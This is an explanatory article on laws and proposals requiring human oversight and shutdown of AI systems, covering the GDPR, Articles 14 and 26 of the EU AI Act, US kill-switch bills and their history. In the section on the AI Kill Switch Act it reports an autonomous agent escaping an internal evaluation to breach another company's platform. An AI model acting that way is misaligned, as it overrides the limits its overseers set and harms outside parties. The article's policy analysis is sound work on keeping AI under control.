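# Legal and policy requirements for human oversight and shutdown of AI systems

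## What do laws mean by human oversight and shutdown capability?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means the arrangements that let people monitor an AI system, understand its output, and overrule or stop it. Shutdown capability is narrower, covering only the technical and organisational ability to stop a system from running. It is popularly called a "kill switch", which is slightly misleading because an AI system seldom has a single switch. The European Union has written oversight into two major laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data, and the AI Act, its general AI law. For the United States, *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) puts the number of government policies that require some human involvement in algorithmic decisions at over forty. In 2026, members of Congress also began to introduce bills about stopping AI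 systems, including the AI Kill Switch Act.

### Three demands

A law can require that a person be able to overrule a decision, that an operator be able to stop a system, or that a state be able to order a system stopped. People often conflate these three requirements in public debate.

When a bank's software refuses someone a loan, the GDPR entitles the applicant to human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the result, provided the decision rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects her. These rights apply only to her own case, and the software keeps scoring other applicants. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economics institute ZEW, described a similar power in Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, saying that oversight at its most basic is the ability to intervene or overrule an algorithm's decision.

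An operator's power to stop an AI system applies to the system as a whole. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, companies that build the most powerful AI systems would have to be able to slow, pause or switch off those systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security itself order a slowdown or shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

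An organization can have one of these powers without the others. A bank's staff may be able to reverse any refusal by its scoring software but have no procedure for taking the software offline outside business hours. A developer that can shut off its model in minutes may offer no recourse to a person the model misjudged. A state order to stop a system achieves little unless the operator is able to stop it, but an operator can have that ability even if the state has no power to order a shutdown. Some politicians prefer that arrangement. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, who would leave the power to shut models down with the companies that own them and keep every government away from it.

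California's government has outlined a middle course. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language news report, describes recommendations that would require the developer to try to contain a fault first. The state would step in only if there were grave danger and the company could not or would not act. The state's order would stay in force while the company challenged it in court. The legislature has not yet turned these proposals into law.

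### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Most writing about oversight describes the person by their position relative to the system. A human in the loop must approve, or can intervene in, each decision before it takes effect. For example, if a bank's model recommends refusing a loan, no letter goes out until a loan officer signs it. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can step in. For example, a trader can monitor and halt a program that buys and sells thousands of times an hour, but cannot approve each order. A human in command decides whether, when and how anyone uses the system. For example, a hospital board decides whether to buy a triage tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency, which wards will use it and when to drop it, perhaps without ever seeing a ranking.

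*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's responses help to train the model. The weapons debate gave the contrast between "in" and "on" the loop its legal weight, because the lawfulness of using force could depend on it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that deliver force only on a human command (in the loop), those that act under an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that act without any human input (out of the loop).

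Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was in effect out of the loop. It also cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons yet warned that oversight would fail if the operator merely rubber-stamped each engagement.

*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Defense Department policy, though the Pentagon is often thought to require one. The department's Directive 3000.09 instead sorted weapons by what they can do once activated. Its earlier text allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to select and engage targets when defending crewed bases and vehicles against attacks that were time-critical or came in overwhelming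 numbers, but barred them from selecting humans as targets. The 2023 version, quoted in DefenseScoop (2023), classifies a weapon that can engage targets without further operator input as autonomous even when an operator can override it. This classification is stricter than "on the loop" suggests, but the terms "are routinely conflated", according to the law and policy journal Just Security.

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines that applied the weapons terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" to civilian AI. The guidelines replaced the last weapons category, "out of the loop", with "in command". The weapons categories were ordered by decreasing human control, but the European ones do not follow a single scale. A person in command has more authority than someone who handles individual decisions, such as a loan officer, while being less involved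 in each one.

The definitions also overlap. A footnote in the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines human-in-the-loop oversight as human intervention in every decision cycle, which it calls in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". Its definition of human-on-the-loop oversight includes intervention during the system's design as well as monitoring in operation. Its definition of human-in-command oversight includes ensuring that someone can override a decision, which seems much like the loan officer's role.

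Some writers prefer the term "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the costs.

Having a person approve each decision gives the strongest control, but it is the slowest method, and approval becomes a formality once the volume rises. Monitoring keeps the system fast but relies on people staying alert, and their attention fades. High-level review of the whole system works at any scale but detects harm to individuals late. A sensible organisation therefore combines all three. For example, a board approves the lending model, staff monitor it, and a loan officer signs every refusal above a certain sum.

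### Why the categories are too coarse

The term "human in the loop" covers both a loan officer who has an hour for each file, sees the applicant's documents and may depart from the software's score, and one who clears four hundred files a day, sees only the score and must justify every departure to a manager. It describes their position in the process but not their time, information or authority, which determine whether they will catch a wrong refusal.

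Crootof and colleagues, who are law professors, define a human in the loop as anyone involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm. They deliberately include people who can't do any good there, because legislators tend to use the idea this way. By this definition, a hiring system has a human in the loop if a recruiter could change its rejections, even if the recruiter never looks at them, but not if it rejects applicants with no person involved.

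Crootof and colleagues add that whether a human is in the loop depends on how broadly the task is defined. An elevator travels to the requested floor by itself, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop. A regulator who looks only at the last step will overlook the people who designed the system, chose its data and set its thresholds. Crootof and colleagues see this problem in Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers solely automated decisions with significant effects. Earlier automated steps can escape it, though they may have nearly settled the outcome. They recommend regulating the whole arrangement of people and machines.

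Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, keep the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" but replace the spatial picture with a causal test of whether the system would produce its output if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If it would, and the person could still prevent or change the output, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop. An older scale of automation puts a computer that acts if the human approves one level below a computer that gives the human limited time to veto. Baum and Laux regard that step as a change in kind, because the second computer acts unless the human objects. On their test, a loan officer is on the loop if a refusal letter goes out unless she objects by five o'clock, while Crootof and colleagues would still place her in the loop.

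The same person can be in several positions at once. In one of Baum and Laux's examples, a driver must confirm each lane change (in the loop) and can override a route the car picks (on the loop). Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or override, so the driver can only adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control. They distinguish it from control during operation and from periodic review, such as a weekly audit, which comes too late to change the decision under review and can only improve later ones.

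From this they draw a stronger conclusion, that human oversight in the legal sense is oversight "on the loop", in which the overseer stands outside the process, prepared and able to intervene. Someone who has to click "approve" for the process to continue is part of it. On this view, Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better than the GDPR's wording, which a perfunctory approver could satisfy. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems (those in categories the act treats strictly, such as hiring and credit). *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes up the argument and concludes that an approval step passed as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

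This definition is contestable. The European Commission listed the human in the loop as one way of achieving oversight, and Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles, though this creates a conflict between them. The weaker claim, that a position in the loop does not by itself amount to oversight, is much harder to dispute. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), the EDPS asks for three things that being in the loop does not guarantee: operators should be able to override decisions, have the information to evaluate them, and be able to act independently "without fear of repercussions".

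### What, exactly, stops?

Shutdown is also ambiguous. It can mean anything from interrupting a single response to turning off a data center, and each of these leaves something running.

| What stops | What may carry on | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|
| One output, such as a refusal or a trade | The system, for everyone else | A reviewer or user |
| One agent session, a single run of a system that takes many steps with tools towards a goal | Other sessions, and whatever the agent has already sent, bought or started | The user or the organisation running it |
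| One deployed system, such as a hospital's triage tool | The same model inside other products | The hospital or the supplier |
| All hosted access to a model | Copies on other people's machines | The developer and its cloud companies |
| Every copy of a model | Nothing of that model | Possibly nobody, once copies have spread |
| A training run | Earlier models already in use | The developer or the owner of the computers |
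| A data centre | Copies and training runs elsewhere | Its operator, or a state that can compel the operator |

The largest gap is between cutting off hosted access and stopping every copy of a model. A developer that runs a model on servers it controls can refuse all requests. If it has published the model's parameters (open weights), anyone with enough hardware can run the model, and the developer can't shut down those copies. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that AI is on phones, laptops and company networks, and "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". The California proposals include measures to halt training, disable agents and restrict access in coordination with cloud companies, but Al Bayan reports that the state concedes how hard it is to disable models already on independent outside servers.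 California's earlier bill SB 1047 limited "full shutdown" to the copies and derivatives that the developer controlled.

A higher level of shutdown isn't necessarily safer. Cutting off all hosted access to a model also cuts off every hospital and business that built on it, and Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned ITPro that a shutdown switch triggered too aggressively or without clear standards could cause economic harm. Throttling, which slows a system without shutting it down, is meant for such cases. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) criticizes current proposals for not specifying who can order a shutdown, what it covers and when it is justified.

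### Law, standards and promises

A requirement's legal force depends on the kind of document that contains it. A statute or an EU regulation binds everyone within its scope, and an authority or court can act against those who ignore it. A bill binds nobody until it passes. An internal rule such as the Pentagon's directive binds the organisation that issued it, and it affects private companies only when they sell to that organisation.

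Technical standards explain how to do something, such as design and test a stop function. Following them is normally voluntary, but a law can give them legal effect. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law once the Official Journal has cited that standard. A company may take another approach, but then has to show that its approach complies. In the United States, the Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in September 2026, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards, guidelines and best practices for controlling AI agents. That duty would not by itself require companies to follow the standards.

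Guidelines and voluntary commitments are weaker still. The European Commission stated that its expert group's 2019 guidelines were non-binding and created no new legal obligations, though existing EU laws already reflected some of the same requirements. A company that breaks its own promise to keep a model under control risks embarrassment, and perhaps a consumer-protection case if the promise misled its customers. Guidance from a regulator falls between voluntary commitments and binding law. For example, an EDPS (2026) checklist advises that riskier processing needs more formalised and robust oversight. This advice does not change the law, but EU institutions would be unwise to ignore their own supervisor's interpretation of the rules.

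### Four questions for any mandate

What a law means by human oversight or shutdown capability depends on whom it binds, what triggers the duty, what that party must then do, and what follows a breach. These details matter a great deal in the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026.

The bill would bind few companies. According to Broadband Breakfast, training the system must have cost over $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, and an operator that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Covered companies would always have to keep a shutdown capability, under rules due 90 days after enactment. Other duties would apply only after an event. A company would have to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could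 then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The bill's trigger looks like its weakest part. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. On a plain reading, the bill might not have covered that breach. A covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began inside an internal evaluation, though one could argue that it was no longer part of the test once the agent reached another company's systems. The breach also involved a model that OpenAI had not released, which is harder to argue around because the bill covers only systems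 that a company offers to third parties.

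## How did human oversight become a legal duty?

The duty grew out of data protection law, which European countries began to write in the 1970s, long before anyone regulated AI as such. In early 1974 the French press and public reacted strongly to SAFARI, a government project to link all public registers and files through a single identifier for each person. The prime minister forbade departments to connect any more files without his permission. The government then appointed a commission to propose safeguards. Its report, usually known as the Tricot report, came out as Commission Informatique et libertés (1975). A later report by the lower house of the French parliament presents France's 1978 data protection law as the result of both the linked files and the commission's work.

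### France, 1978

The Tricot commission found few actual abuses and worried more about the future, especially about the computer's reputation for never making a mistake. The commission wrote that a computer can detect a contradiction in its data but cannot be surprised by a conclusion that follows logically and is still false, biased or immoral. Because people think the computer is infallible, its results carry an authority that whoever ordered them will usually find convenient to invoke.

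The commission accepted computers that inform a decision, as long as a person really exercised judgment before making it. It said that leaving the assessment of human situations entirely to a computer would be a "démission", an abdication. It also said that an official who consults a complicated model, such as one of a city's transport system, usually can't take it apart and has only common sense to challenge it with, so power passes to the specialists who built it.

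Parliament turned part of this into a two-level rule, which appears in the final text of the French Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977). An administrative or private decision that involved an assessment of human behaviour could not have an automated profile of the person as its "seul fondement", its only basis. The rule for court decisions omits the word "seul". An employer could therefore use a computerised personality profile if somebody weighed it together with other factors, but on a natural reading a judge could not rely on one at all. Forty years later the rapporteur for a new data protection bill, Forteza (2018), proposed the stricter rule for courts again in almost the same words in *Amendement n° CL104*, and the committee adopted it.

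The 1978 law added other protections to this ban. Everyone had the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. The law also set up a supervisory authority, the CNIL, whose *1er rapport annuel* (1980) covers its activities from December 1978 onwards. The CNIL could inspect any system on site and, in exceptional circumstances, order security measures as drastic as destroying the media that held the data. This power resembles the emergency orders in today's AI bills.

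### Article 15 of the 1995 directive

Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, traces Article 15 of the EU's Data Protection Directive to the French provisions and notes that fewer than a handful of countries had copied them before the directive required member states to do so. Article 15 gave every person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision had legal or other significant effects on them and the processing was meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work.

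In 1990, while drafting the directive, the European Commission argued that people would lose all influence over powerful institutions that made decisions based solely on a person's "data shadow". In 1992 it added that a computer's result "has an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. The Tricot commission had raised almost the same worry about infallibility. Bygrave also sees a concern for human dignity in these passages, and suggests that the insult of being judged by a machine could, in some circumstances, count as a significant effect in itself.

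In the Commission's examples of how the rule would work, an employer could not reject a job-seeker solely because of a computerised psychological test. The European Parliament wanted to allow such decisions when the person consented, but the Commission refused because a job-seeker is in no position to bargain. A bank could approve loans on a score alone, but if the score was bad, it might, for instance, have to postpone its answer until a person had studied the case. The Commission also wanted human judgment to play a larger part when the danger to the individual was greater, an idea that returned in the AI Act.

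Article 15 was weaker than the French ban in that it only required states to give people a right they could exercise, while the French law prohibited certain decisions. Bygrave points out that a state could comply by letting people object, and allow automated decisions to continue until somebody did. Even a successful objection only obliged the organisation to review its criteria critically, not to change them.

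If "solely" were read strictly, no decision would qualify, because people write the programs. Bygrave therefore proposes that a decision is solely automated when nobody actively assesses the machine's result before it becomes a decision, even if a person formally signs it. The issue came up again in a 2014 study by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which advised that human intervention must be real and not merely formal, according to a question to the French government published by the Assemblée nationale.

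The GDPR replaced the directive. Its Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, kept the word "solely", but its text no longer requires the processing to evaluate the person. In a later chapter, *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, Bygrave considers the new article stronger than the old one, at least on its face.

### The ethics documents of 2019 to 2021

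Data protection law deals with decisions about people, so it gives little protection to someone run over by a warehouse robot, which has made no decision about them. The ethics documents on AI that appeared from 2019 onwards extended the idea of human involvement to this kind of harm.

The European expert group whose loop categories appeared earlier published its guidelines in April 2019, listing "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements. Under "agency", the group restated the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Under "oversight", it addressed AI systems that undermine people's autonomy or have other adverse effects, which is broad enough to include physical accidents. It also proposed that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance the system needs. This makes oversight one way of managing risk,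 which an organisation can partly replace with others.

A month later the member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted principles on AI. The original text mentioned a "capacity for human determination" only as an example of the safeguards that AI developers and users should put in place, as appropriate to the context. In 2024 the OECD replaced this example with human agency and oversight, and added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm. The revised principles are closer to a shutdown requirement, but they remain non-binding.

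UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which its member states adopted in November 2021, focused more on responsibility. It acknowledges that people will sometimes hand control to AI systems because the systems work better, but says that the decision to do so stays with people and that no system can replace "ultimate human responsibility and accountability". It also says that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI. It extends oversight beyond individual reviewers to include oversight by the public, which the EU's oversight article does not include.

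### From the White Paper to Article 14

The Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020 was the first step from ethics to legislation. It called for "an appropriate involvement by human beings" but only in high-risk applications, and it gave four examples of what this might mean:

- A person reviews the output before it takes effect, so that, for instance, only a human may reject an application for social security benefits.
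- The output takes effect at once and a person can review it afterwards, as with a refused credit card.
- A person monitors the system and can intervene or deactivate it, as with a stop button in a driverless car.
- The designers build in limits, so that the car stops operating when poor visibility makes its sensors unreliable.

The Commission's proposal for the AI Act followed in April 2021. Its Article 14 built mainly on the third example. The people overseeing a high-risk system had to be able to understand it, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it. Article 14 kept the requirement for human approval before an output takes effect only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, where two people had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. A benefits office could therefore let software reject applications without breaching Article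 14, provided its staff could effectively oversee the software, though the GDPR might still prohibit this.

The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its version in December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. Three parts of the article changed noticeably.

| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Act as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system | "fully understand" | "understand" | "sufficiently understand" | "properly understand" |
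| Stopping it | a "stop" button or similar procedure | same | the stop must end in a "safe state", unless human interference increases the risk or harms performance | "safe state" kept, exception dropped |
| Confirming a biometric match | two people | two people separately, with possible exemptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum | two people with competence, training and authority | both sets of changes kept |

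Requiring people to "fully" understand a system was unrealistic, because nobody, including the developers, fully understands a large neural network. Adding "safe state" made the duty more precise, because interrupting a system can cause harm, as when a car switches off in the fast lane. Parliament's exception to the stop function would have let a provider argue that its system was better without human interference, and the negotiators dropped it.

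Parliament also wanted the people in charge of oversight to have the support and authority to do their job. The Act as adopted places this duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Parliament also proposed writing general principles for all AI systems into the law, including one that tied human agency and oversight to human dignity. The Act mentions these principles only in its recitals, the explanatory preamble, which creates no duties of its own.

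### Dignity and safety

Two rationales for human oversight recur in this history. The first is that a machine alone should not judge a person, and the second is that someone must be able to prevent harm. They often support the same requirements, but not always.

Suppose a benefits office has software that makes fewer mistakes than its caseworkers. If oversight exists only to prevent harm, the office should spend its money on testing rather than on a caseworker who will mostly overturn correct results. If oversight exists to protect dignity, the claimant is owed a person who can listen to her explain why she missed an appointment and who will answer for refusing her benefits, even if the software is more accurate.

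This is why the resulting rules differ so much. A rule based on dignity gives the affected person a right, covers only decisions about people, and applies case by case, so it provides no reason to put a stop button on a warehouse robot. A rule based on safety puts a duty on those who build and run the system, and they can fulfil it with a trained engineer who never meets anyone the system might harm. It also implies that people should not intervene when doing so is dangerous, which was the reasoning behind Parliament's dropped exception.

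Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, mostly follows the safety rationale, since its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Including fundamental rights brings back some of the older concern, but the article treats it as a risk that the provider must reduce and gives nobody a right to a human decision.

The dignity rationale has two versions. In the first, automated judgment is wrong because it insults the person judged. That person should therefore be able to waive the protection, and a right to object, as in the 1995 directive, is enough. In the second, which the Tricot commission held, it is wrong because the decision-maker gives up a responsibility, so the judged person's consent doesn't matter and a ban makes more sense. The French rule for courts fits the second version because defendants can't choose to be judged by an algorithm.

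### A principle adopted before the evidence

Lawmakers can be criticized for adopting human oversight before anyone had shown that it works. The Tricot commission acknowledged that it had no French precedent for its proposed controls on computer models and considered foreign laws too recent to be decisive. In the early 1990s, the European Commission worried that people trust machines too much, yet its remedy was to require a person, who might also trust the machine too much. Thirty years later, the same worry appeared in Article 14, under which overseers are meant to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Experiments on human overseers offer little encouragement that this awareness helps.

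Defenders of these laws can reply that legislators never expected human review to be the only safeguard. The Tricot commission wanted model builders to disclose their data and the reasoning behind their programs, and officials who relied on such models to say so and answer questions from experts. Oversight was one of seven requirements in the 2019 guidelines. The AI Act combines the oversight duty in Article 14 with duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and robustness, so that a system should be reasonably safe before anyone starts overseeing it.

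The reply is fairly convincing for the AI Act, although a provider may tolerate more errors in its system because it counts on the overseer to catch them. It is much weaker for Article 15 and its successor in the GDPR, where human involvement determines whether the protection applies. If a bank employee approves decisions without properly reviewing them, applicants may lose their right and get nothing in return, unless the courts read "solely" as Bygrave does.

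## What does Article 14 of the EU AI Act require?

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Article 26 requires the deployer, which uses the system professionally, to appoint people to oversee it. Neither article obliges those people to step in when the system gets something wrong.

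The article has five paragraphs. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an annotated online copy of the law as of 27 July 2026, shows no changes to them since the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

### What the provider must make possible

Under the basic duty in paragraph 1, providers must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that natural persons (humans, not companies) can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Even thorough testing before sale does not satisfy this duty.

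Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether they arise from using the system as intended or from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters most, according to this paragraph, where risks persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. A provider should therefore not be able to excuse a sloppy system by promising that somebody will check its output.

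Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build a measure into the system where this is technically feasible, such as a limit on the dose that an infusion pump will deliver unless a nurse confirms it. It can also identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second radiologist read every scan that the software marks as clear. Either kind may be enough alone, so a provider could in principle put all its oversight measures in the deployer's instructions if it can show that this suits the risk.

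Paragraph 4 turns the general duty into five abilities. The provider must supply the system in such a way that its overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations to a human decision-maker;
- interpret its output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist;
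- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Automation bias is an awkward item on this list because a provider can build a stop button but can't make another company's employees aware of the bias. It can only encourage that awareness, for instance by hiding the system's recommendation until the reviewer has written down her own view. Experiments are needed to find out whether such measures work.

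Overriding an output affects one case, while the stop button halts one deployer's use of the system. Neither affects the same product at other companies. The Act does not define "safe state", and what counts as one depends on the system. A surgical robot might have to withdraw its instrument from the patient before it stops. For exam-scoring software, a safe state might mean that marks already given stay provisional until a teacher has checked them.

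The legislators' explanation of Article 14, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Recital 73*, includes the aim that a system should, where appropriate, have built-in operational constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself" and should respond to its human operator. Article 14 contains nothing so explicit, and this is the closest the Act's oversight rules come to addressing an AI system that resists its operators. An authority could not penalise a provider for ignoring a recital, but a court might use it to interpret "effectively" in paragraph 1.

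The recital also calls for mechanisms that help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene". A stop button alone would not do this, because overseers also need to know what should worry them. For example, a provider might have the system warn them when a case looks unlike its training data.

### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, for example, staff may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. These two people are gates in Baum and Laux's terms, because staff can't act without their confirmation. Whether the stadium may use such cameras at all is a separate question, largely one of data protection law.

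Recital 73 justifies the rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match, but makes it easy to satisfy. The two people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. It could be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically, and two colleagues could produce such a log by each clicking "confirm". The word "separately" suggests that each person must examine the images themselves, but neither the article nor the recital bars the second person from knowing what the first decided.

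The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception has to be provided for by law, but it covers the users with the most power over the people their systems identify.

The police face other limits instead. The Act bans most live facial recognition by police in public places. To search recorded material, Article 26 requires them to obtain authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. They don't need authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts linked to the offence. They also may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output. The GDPR uses "solely" in a similar way, and one officer who looks at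 the match and some other evidence might satisfy the requirement.

### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". A clerk who knows the system thoroughly but needs her manager's permission to depart from its score has competence without authority. A clerk who can overrule the system but has forty seconds for each case probably lacks support, though Article 26 does not mention time.

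Beyond this, the deployer is free to organise its own staff and resources when carrying out the measures the provider indicated. The Act sets no staffing ratio and no minimum number of cases to review. The provider's instructions therefore matter a lot, because a deployer that follows sparse instructions with qualified staff has a good claim to have done its part.

Deployers must also monitor the system, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and cooperate with the authorities. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law.

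Some deployers don't realize that they have oversight responsibilities of their own. Before the EU postponed the rules, a consultant writing for the privacy association IAPP described a recurring belief among deployers that evidence of oversight is "the vendor's job". The belief is understandable because Article 14 addresses the provider, but a vendor can't show that a customer's recruiters have the authority to overrule its software.

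### No duty to intervene

Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign it. Neither specifies what the overseer must do in a given case. If a recruiter notices that the software has ranked a strong candidate last and leaves the ranking uncorrected for no good reason, she has not breached the AI Act, because it places no duties on her personally. Her employer has not breached it through that one lapse either, provided she had the competence, training, authority and support that Article 26 requires. If she and her colleagues never correct anything, that might be evidence that the employer failed to provide one of these, or that the provider's design doesn't allow effective oversight.

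Article 26 contains one duty to stop using a system. When a deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale). After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The duty to suspend binds the organisation and concerns the system rather than individual decisions, so one bad ranking would probably not trigger it.

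There are reasonable grounds for not requiring the overseer to correct every error. She could fulfil such a duty only if she could recognise every error, and if she could do that reliably, there would be little need for the software. The duty would also shift blame for a bad design onto an employee who had no part in it, and a nervous reviewer might overrule correct outputs to protect herself.

The power to override an AI system's output does little to help an applicant if nobody uses it. Someone harmed by an uncorrected error has to rely on other law, such as the ban on discrimination or the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

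### A CV-screening tool

The European Commission's general guide to the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. For instance, a software company might sell a tool that scores CVs from 0 to 100 to a supermarket chain, which uses it to fill 40 warehouse jobs from 3,000 applicants.

Before the sale, the software company has to work out how a recruiter could oversee the tool. The tool might show, next to each score, the parts of the CV that influenced it most, and flag CVs unlike those it learned from, such as ones with foreign qualifications. The company's instructions should explain the tool's known weaknesses, for example that it underrates people who took a career break. A recruiter should be able to move an applicant up the list without asking anyone's permission. When somebody stops the tool, it should send no rejections, and every application without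 a score should go into a queue for a person to read, because the tool would not have halted in a safe state if it left those applicants marked as rejected.

The company can leave other measures to the supermarket chain. For instance, its instructions might tell recruiters to read a random sample of 50 low-scoring CVs in each round. The company also has duties outside Article 14. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of part of the Act, lists these duties, which include putting the tool through a conformity assessment before sale, drawing up a declaration of conformity, affixing the CE marking and taking corrective action when something is wrong.

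The supermarket chain has to choose the recruiters who will oversee the tool, train them and let them depart from its scores. It must tell applicants that it uses the tool on them. It must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. This duty would matter if its own employees apply for the jobs. Where the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment, the chain should use the software company's information to carry it out. It must also keep the tool's logs.

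If a recruiter reports in the third week that hardly any applicant over 55 has scored above 40, the chain has reason to think the tool endangers fundamental rights. It must then suspend the tool and inform the software company and the authority.

Suppose instead that nothing so obvious happens. Reading all 3,000 CVs at three minutes each would take 150 hours, so the recruiters read only the 200 highest-scoring and the random 50, which takes about twelve and a half hours. One of the 2,750 unread CVs belongs to a woman whose career break the tool misread. The recruiters could have corrected her score at any time, but they never saw it. Both companies may well have complied with Articles 14 and 26.

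### Which systems the rules cover

The Act uses two lists to define high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses of AI, which Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says include hiring and managing workers, credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and the courts. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

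Adding a human does not take a system off either list. According to the law firms Arthur Cox and Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement has no effect on classification, because it can't change the purpose or area for which a provider intends its system. A vendor therefore cannot avoid Article 14 by describing its CV tool as decision support.

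Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, such as a tool that only converts CVs into a uniform format. The provider still has to document why it thinks the exemption applies. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, another law firm's commentary, notes that the exemption is unavailable where the system profiles people. A tool that scores applicants from their CVs profiles them, so it does not qualify.

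The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 does not apply to autonomous weapons. It also excludes personal, non-professional use. AI trading programs fall outside Article 14 because they are on neither of the Act's lists of high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that providers established outside the EU are covered when they sell there. Open-source high-risk systems are covered too.

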